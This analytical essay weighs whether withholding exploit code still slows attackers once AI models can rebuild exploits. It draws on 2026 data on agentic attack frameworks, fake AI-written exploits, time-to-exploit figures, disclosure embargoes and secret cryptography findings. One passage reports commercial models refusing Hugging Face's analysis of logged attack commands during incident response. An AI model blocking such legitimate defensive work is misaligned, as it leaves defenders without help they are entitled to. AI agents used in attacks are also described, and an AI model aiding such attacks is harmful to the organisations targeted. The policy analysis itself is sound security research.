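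An attacker's behaviour gives other clues. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. Google also found that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect. The best evidence is a record from the attacker's side. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz, uses leaked logs from the operator of one attack.

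Leaked logs and exposed servers come from careless operators, so the documented cases probably include too many beginners and too few skilled attackers, whose AI-written exploits may look human-written. Security companies may also err in the other direction by attributing any fast, noisy attack to an AI agent, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Proof that an attacker used AI would not show whether the attacker needed it, because an investigator would see the same AI-written exploit either way. The model might have saved time for a group that could have written the exploit itself, doing in two hours what would have taken the group two days. Or it might have written an exploit that the group could not have written at all, removing the barrier that withholding code was meant to create.

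### Attackers' use of published tools

Many of the AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 relied on a program that someone else had published for honest use. Markovic reports that attackers have adopted at least five open-source frameworks that use AI agents to test a network's defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using the best known of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. McCarthy and Ramati report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents over three weeks that autumn, and they link it to such frameworks.

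Criminals did much the same with Metasploit's BlueKeep exploit. A coding agent could perhaps have built something like ARTEX for the recent attackers, but they used ARTEX itself. This suggests that convenience still affects what attackers do and that releasing a packaged tool still helps them.

But the same record gives a single developer less reason to withhold a tool, because several similar frameworks were available and attackers could have switched to another. Google also saw some groups experimenting with software they had built themselves, and found evidence that one group linked to China was developing its own automated framework, probably for espionage. Withholding a tool would have affected groups like these the least.

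### Exploits that do not work

Otto reports that after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably generated them. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) describes the same problem as seen by VulnCheck, a company that collects and tests public exploits. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for flaws that attract much attention. Pages that contain only a polished description or a placeholder, with no exploit code, are even more common.

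By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and analyses, 87% of its 2025 total. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 28,000, roughly 40% more than in 2025. The increase in working exploits would be smaller if the share of worthless material has grown.

The failures suggest that success rates in laboratory studies overstate how often people get working exploits in practice. Many people can now get a model to produce something that looks like an exploit, but they either cannot tell whether it works or do not check. These failures give defenders limited protection. If 300 people post an exploit for a flaw and 1% of the exploits work, three working exploits are public. An attacker with a copy of the vulnerable software can test them all, and an agent may be able to repair some of those that fail.

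Fake exploits also make it harder to measure the effect of withholding code. If a database records when someone first posted an "exploit" for React2Shell or the PHP flaws, no working code may have been public on that date. Researchers who compare it with the date of the first attack would conclude that the attackers had public code that worked, when they may have had none.

### Time from disclosure to attack

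Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that Google's Mandiant puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days. The time is counted from when a fix becomes available, so a negative number means that attacks began before the fix. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a figure from Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) measures how long after publication flaws were confirmed as exploited, using the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

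| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, as Czarniak reports | Release of the fix | First known attack | Average of −7 days |
| Rapid7, as Pogorelec reports | Disclosure | Start of attacks | 71% within a week |
| CISA's catalogue, as Heaton reports | Publication of the CVE entry | Entry in the catalogue | Median of 272 days; 23% within a week |

The CISA figures come from 1,656 flaws, and their median of nine months overstates how long attackers take. Attackers may have used a flaw long before it entered the catalogue. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, its own counts from such catalogues use the date a flaw was listed, not the date exploitation began. CISA also started its catalogue only in 2021 and added many older flaws, which lengthens the gaps.

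Studies of recent flaws can have the opposite bias, because they cannot yet include attacks that come a year after publication. Of the 1,656 flaws in Heaton's figures, 388 entered the catalogue before publication or within a week after it, and another 117 within a month. Counting only the first month gives 505 exploited flaws, 77% of them exploited within a week. Over the whole record the share is 23%, although the attackers' behaviour is the same.

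A figure such as Rapid7's 71% is hard to compare with a lower one from an earlier period unless both studies tracked each flaw for the same length of time. Mandiant's 29% for 2023 covered only flaws that attackers first exploited after a fix existed.

Averages also combine N-days with zero-days, a problem that matters more for withholding. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix, and often before the maker knows about them. Those attackers have not read the fix or the advisory, because neither exists yet. Withholding an exploit from the later publication could not have stopped their attacks, but these attacks still lower the average.

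Suppose that attackers always take 20 days after a fix to exploit an N-day, and always start using a zero-day 30 days before its fix. If a share z of exploited flaws are zero-days, the average time to exploit is

20(1 − z) − 30z = 20 − 50z.

When the share of zero-days rises from 40% to 54%, the average time from fix to exploitation falls from zero to minus seven days, even though nobody in the example has become faster at turning a fix into an exploit. In reality, both the mix and the speed may have changed, and the average alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

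### How many known flaws attackers exploited

The number of N-days that attackers exploit is a better guide. Google examined flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic reports that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, and that zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11.

Subtracting zero-days from these totals gives a rough estimate of N-days. In 2025, eight zero-days a month comes to about 96 of the 127 flaws, leaving 31 N-days, or 2.6 a month. In 2026, eleven a month comes to about 88 of the 141, leaving 53 N-days, or 6.6 a month. Attackers therefore seem to have exploited N-days about two and a half times as often in 2026 as in 2025. Because the monthly averages are rounded, the true ratio could be from about two to a little more than three.

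One would expect this if AI had made it easier to build exploits from published material, but other things could also have caused it. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers many more to choose from. Free attack frameworks help attackers find targets as well as write exploits. Investigators who are looking harder for attacks will also find more of them.

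Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) states in its summary that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation, but says only that it is "possible" that attackers use AI to exploit N-days. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because Google measured the pace of exploitation but only inferred that AI was the cause.

Exploitation also remains rare. By Google's count, attackers used about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, so easy exploit writing has not led them to attack every flaw. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. That 1% is about four times Google's overall rate, though the two organisations may count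 differently. It covers only flaws that AI discovered, so it is poor evidence about whether attackers use AI.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to a CyberScoop article that month, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but that none was novel and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

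AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in rebuilt exploits. Google found attackers using stolen passwords as well as unpatched software, and an attacker with a password needs no exploit. Where the victim had left a known flaw unpatched, the NCSC's statement implies that a fix or other protection was available. These victims have a large D, so withholding an exploit for a few weeks would only have postponed many of these attacks.

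### Data that would isolate the effect of withholding

Existing catalogues record that a flaw exists and sometimes that attackers have used it, but not whether a researcher withheld a working exploit. A withheld exploit therefore looks the same as one that nobody wrote. CVE entries also have no standard label even for flaws that AI discovered, let alone for attacks that AI assisted.

To measure the effect of withholding code, researchers would need to know when each flaw's fix and advisory each appeared, when someone first published an exploit that an independent tester had found to work, and when sensors first recorded a successful attack. They would also need to know who had a private exploit and how hard the flaw was to exploit. Some of this data already exists, because VulnCheck tests public exploits and several organisations run decoy machines that record attacks.

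With those dates, researchers could measure how much attacks increase when working code is published, much as Microsoft did with crash counts for BlueKeep. If attackers can now write such code themselves, more of them should be active before publication, and the increase at publication should be smaller than before. An equally large increase would mean that the lack of published code had still been holding attackers back.

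A new exploit draws attention to a flaw as well as supplying code, which makes the code's own effect hard to measure. The many fake exploits could help, because a convincing fake attracts attention without giving anyone a working attack. Researchers could compare the number of successful attacks after a fake with the number after a real exploit for a similar flaw. Any extra attacks after the real one would be a better estimate of what the code contributed, although agents that can repair a fake would blur the difference.

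A randomised trial would be more convincing. Security companies often hold exploits that they intend to publish eventually. For flaws that already have a fix, they could randomly choose which exploits to publish now and which to publish a month later, then compare attacks on the two groups of flaws during that month. No company would have to publish an exploit earlier than it was willing to.

The size of such a trial would depend on how much difference publishing code still makes. If publication caused a difference within the month as large as the one in Kenna Security's data (20% against under 3%), a trial with about 50 flaws in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If publication now raised the rate only from 3% to 6%, the same chance would require about 750 flaws in each group, probably more than any one company could supply.

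Only AI companies can see when customers ask their models to rebuild an exploit, and for which flaw. If they published counts of these requests by date, with the share they blocked, researchers could see whether interest begins with the advisory, the fix or the first public exploit. The counts would miss people running their own open-weight models, though, and would mix defenders' requests with attackers'.

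## What withholding costs defenders, and what else can be held back

Where withholding exploit code still delays attackers, researchers have to weigh that delay against what honest users lose. Some security specialists think researchers should publish the code. Others are looking for something else to withhold, such as the fix.

### The case for publishing exploit code

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, argues that researchers should publish working exploits. He writes that capable attackers will develop their own exploit for any flaw worth attacking, whether or not a researcher publishes one, but that defenders without a published exploit can't test whether their equipment would detect the attack. He considers this far more dangerous than the extra attacks that publication allows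 from people who could not have written the code. He thinks AI strengthens the case for publishing, because a security company can now give a published exploit to a model and have a detection rule within seconds.

Rapid7 maintains Metasploit and sells security products, so it benefits when more exploits are public. But people who build detection tools know better than most what that work requires. McKee accepts that reckless disclosure does harm and wants the industry to find a middle ground.

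The evidence on skilled attackers supports him. McAfee needed only a week to build a BlueKeep exploit, and AI has made such work faster. But his argument depends on comparing the harm from secret exploits with the harm from public ones, and he gives no figures for that comparison. He concedes that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, and that this makes exploitation more likely. In his opening example, React2Shell, he says attackers used a public exploit to target more than 50 organisations within hours. A secret exploit is also dangerous only if somebody has one and uses it. The first confirmed BlueKeep attackers used Metasploit's published code.

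Defenders can also ask an AI model to write an exploit for testing their own systems. If a model can turn a fix into an exploit for $2,000 or less, a security company no longer depends on the researcher's copy. But if 500 security teams each spent $2,000 rebuilding the same exploit, they would spend $1 million on something the researcher could have given them free, while attackers could pay once and share the result. A few companies would probably do the work for their customers, but defenders who rely on free tools would be left out. A rebuilt exploit is also harder to trust. If it fails against a company's server, the server may be safe or the exploit may be broken, and a tested public exploit would help the company tell which.

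Even a short delay can protect many machines. In June 2019 the number of exposed computers vulnerable to BlueKeep was falling by about 5,200 a day, so a two-day delay at that point meant roughly 10,000 fewer machines at risk. But defenders most urgently need to test their detection in the same early days, before they have finished patching. Withholding therefore makes most sense when most users can install the fix quickly. When many cannot, detection may be their main protection, and the case for giving defenders the code is much stronger.

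### Results that others cannot check

Scientists lose something different when a paper omits its code. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two results that Anthropic researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

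In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why the HAWK attack is easier for others to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so if the code is released, anyone can run it to see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts must still confirm that the proof states the right theorem.

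Omitting the code from a result like the first would remove the easiest way to check it. Having a coding agent rebuild the code independently would be only a partial substitute. If the rebuild works, the original result is probably real, but if it fails, the rebuild itself may be at fault.

### Whom withholding delays

McKee's point about capable attackers is one case of a more general argument that Commey (2026) makes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. Commey mathematically models an AI developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights, treating sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders separately.

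In the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders who are denied the release each find an adequate substitute after a random time, at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. If the release is worth q to a group, immediate publication adds, by time t, an expected

q × e^(−λt).

This is q multiplied by the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Publication therefore adds little for a group that finds substitutes quickly. If defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers do, withholding gives those attackers an advantage.

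Commey stresses that this does not settle whether to publish, because opportunistic attackers have few substitutes and may gain nearly all of q. He compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing weights with minimal restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in about 8% of the cases he computed when he kept his assumptions within narrow ranges, and in 32% when he widened them. Nobody has measured the rates, so his percentages do not estimate how often each policy would be right.

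For exploit code, the waits are days instead of years. Suppose a skilled group needs two days on average to rebuild a withheld exploit, and an unskilled group needs 30. Publishing the exploit immediately would raise the skilled group's chance of having it within a week by 3 percentage points, and the unskilled group's by 79. If a coding agent cuts the unskilled group's average to five days, the increase for that group falls to 25 points. Publication then does less extra harm, and withholding gives less protection, because the group can rebuild the exploit sooner.

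Other parts of Commey's model fit code less well. Its defenders protect people by using the AI model itself, whereas a software fix protects its users even if no defender ever sees the exploit. Defenders therefore usually lose less when an exploit is withheld than when an AI model is, which favours withholding exploits. But an exploit works against one flaw and loses value as users patch, while published weights stay useful for many purposes, so publishing an exploit is less risky than publishing an AI model, especially once most users have the fix. Commey's model also assumes that each group searches independently, but a single exploit posted on a forum can supply everyone at once.

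An AI model is now often the substitute for withheld code, so the rates depend on which models will help attackers and which will help defenders. An attacker can use an open-weight model that refuses almost nothing, while a defender with an ordinary account at a careful provider may get a refusal. Commey describes what happened after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. The company still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted private model ready for work they refuse.

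### Sharing with vetted defenders

One compromise is to give the sensitive material to trustworthy defenders first. Microsoft has done this since 2008 through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. But a member can leak the details. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked through the programme. It then stopped sending exploit code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description when the fix is released.

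Microsoft is in effect withholding working code from companies it had vetted. A company with the fix, a description and a strong AI model could often rebuild the exploit within hours or days. But these companies no longer get the information before everyone else, and losing that head start probably matters more than losing the code.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shares a model instead of details about particular flaws, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similarly strong model. OpenAI has a similar project, Daybreak. OpenAI also planned to limit the most powerful cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

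Such projects leave out defenders nobody thought to invite. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relays a complaint from Anil Madhavapeddy, the maintainer in the cohttp case, that small open-source projects lack access to the best models. He asked anyone listening at Project Glasswing to let the OCaml team in. Small open-source teams are harder to identify and vet than the few users of IBBIS's biological data.

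A head start also helps only if defenders use it in time. In Commey's model, the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute, and before public release at time τ, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and λ is the attackers' rate. Take a one-week head start and defenders who need two days on average. If attackers need ten days on average, the defenders get there first 82% of the time. If AI cuts the attackers' average to one day, the figure drops to 33%, and a longer head start would barely raise it. Defenders would have to work faster.

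### Hiding or disguising the fix

Attackers can start from a fix, so a software maker may do better to withhold the fix until users can install it. Ament and colleagues recommend this because it would close the gap between publishing a fix and releasing the update, which their Firefox attacks used. Withholding the fix does not help users who install the update late, and an attacker can still compare the old and new programs, as Anthropic's test on Windows showed.

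Developing fixes privately is harder for open-source projects, which depend on volunteers reading each other's changes. Fewer people can test a private fix, and companies that build on the software need a warning before the fix is released. Even so, Madhavapeddy has proposed private development of fixes, along with continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a service that relays a website's traffic blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable software. This can protect a site that hasn't yet installed the fix, but only against attacks the service recognises.

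Maintainers can also publish a fix without revealing what it is for. For years, the Linux kernel's developers repaired security flaws with no advisory and an innocuous description. Other maintainers buried the important lines among unrelated changes. Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argues in an essay for the company (2026) that burying a fix no longer works, because AI models can read thousands of changed lines without fatigue. He thinks maintainers might still be able to disguise a fix's purpose, for instance by presenting it as an optimisation or a routine clean-up.

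The Firefox experiment three months later gives some reason to doubt this, because GLM-5.3 found usable fixes despite Mozilla's bland descriptions of them. A more elaborate cover story might hide the fixes better, but it would also mislead honest users. A company that delays routine updates will delay a disguised security fix too, because it won't know the update is urgent.

Nyffenegger also warns researchers against announcing that they have an exploit, even without details. He cites two flaws from July 2026, one in the software library Fastjson and one in WordPress. In both cases, other people built working exploits before the discoverers published their full accounts. He doesn't give times, and those people may have learned more from the published fixes than from the announcements. The cases are therefore better evidence that withholding the full accounts failed to prevent exploits than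 that the announcements alone were enough to produce them.

### Embargo length and weekly releases

AI has made embargoes riskier, since someone else with the same model may find the same flaw. If another person would take a year on average to find it, with equal odds each day, the chance of that happening during a 90-day embargo is 22%. If the average falls to 30 days, the chance rises to 95%, though shortening the embargo to one week would lower it to 21%.

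Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, discussed this problem in April 2026 on the open-source security mailing list oss-security. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he describes a system with a 90-day limit that was struggling with a large number of reports. Handling them all in private had caused accidental leaks. Developers were also putting embargoed reports into public AI services to keep up, and many resisted being told to stop. Making a report public on arrival would let more people help write the fix.

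Colleagues gave Stanley three reasons to keep embargoes. Some AI providers promise business customers not to pass on what they learn from prompts. New data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than the embargo. AI services were slow and expensive, so it was wrong to assume that anyone could easily find the same flaw. This last argument no longer holds up well, as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel showed in November.

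Stanley kept using embargoes but decided to continue reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services. Keeping embargoes seems sensible, because publishing a flaw before a fix exists exposes every user until developers write one. Shortening an embargo helps only if developers can also write and test the fix faster.

Faster releases reduce exposure without anyone having to keep a secret for longer. Mozilla and Google now update Firefox and Chrome every week, but Ament and colleagues warn that this might not be fast enough. They suggest moving fixes more quickly from test versions to the finished browser, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Weekly releases also mean more work for companies that test each update. Users remain exposed until release day to anyone who has found the flaw independently, even if the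 browser maker keeps the fix private.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

The most complete withholding so far concerns flaws that no single company can fix. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and begun strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

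This is close to a rumour in the list of release levels, which runs from rumour to packaged tool. Anthropic disclosed more about its earlier results. It described in detail the HAWK and AES attacks, which affected no system in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack that would need an impossibly large quantum computer to break some post-quantum methods. The companies became far more secretive once deployed systems were at risk.

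Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of such findings. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it, and she argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which gives her argument some support, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

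The US National Security Agency (NSA) has taken a stricter view. It told AI companies to stop using AI for encryption research while it considers tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). The proposed rules include security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the agency, according to a Reuters report cited in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). If Goldwasser is right, a halt would delay the companies that report weaknesses but have little effect on a foreign laboratory that keeps them secret.

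The companies' statement contains little that an attacker could use, but defenders needed more detail, and the government had already given them some. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA issued guidance telling operators of the country's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The same day, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the flagged methods with those still allowed. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the weakness probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, one of the main families of methods that secure web traffic.

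In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already preferred the methods that the new document allows, so Hurst would have expected to see them with or without a new attack. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the guidance to mean that AI has made some elliptic curves unsafe but has not made progress against RSA, the other main family. Schneier later updated his own post to say that a reliable source had told him one common curve was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

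So the announcement and the guidance together hint at where to look, though the hint may be wrong. It is probably much less useful than the hint in the cohttp case. An AI agent can search a small library for a familiar kind of mistake in minutes, whereas a new attack on a widely studied encryption method is a mathematical discovery, and few groups have models that could make it. But those groups include rival laboratories and intelligence agencies, which now know that a search can succeed. The withheld dates would have helped them judge how much effort such a search takes.

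Secrecy also harmed defenders. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" filled by claims that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed replacement of encryption, which could cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms either.

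Defenders can still act without knowing the details, because the recommended remedy is to move to post-quantum methods whichever older method is weak. Culp made the same argument about software fixes in 2001, but an administrator can install most fixes in minutes, while replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. If open-weight models are only months behind in mathematics, as they are on security tests, outsiders could find the same weaknesses before most organisations have finished switching. It may take outsiders longer than that, because the models that found the weaknesses are still unreleased.

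New encryption won't protect messages that someone has already recorded to decrypt later. Withholding the method for breaking the old encryption can only delay their decryption. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people won't care if someone eventually reads their shopping history.
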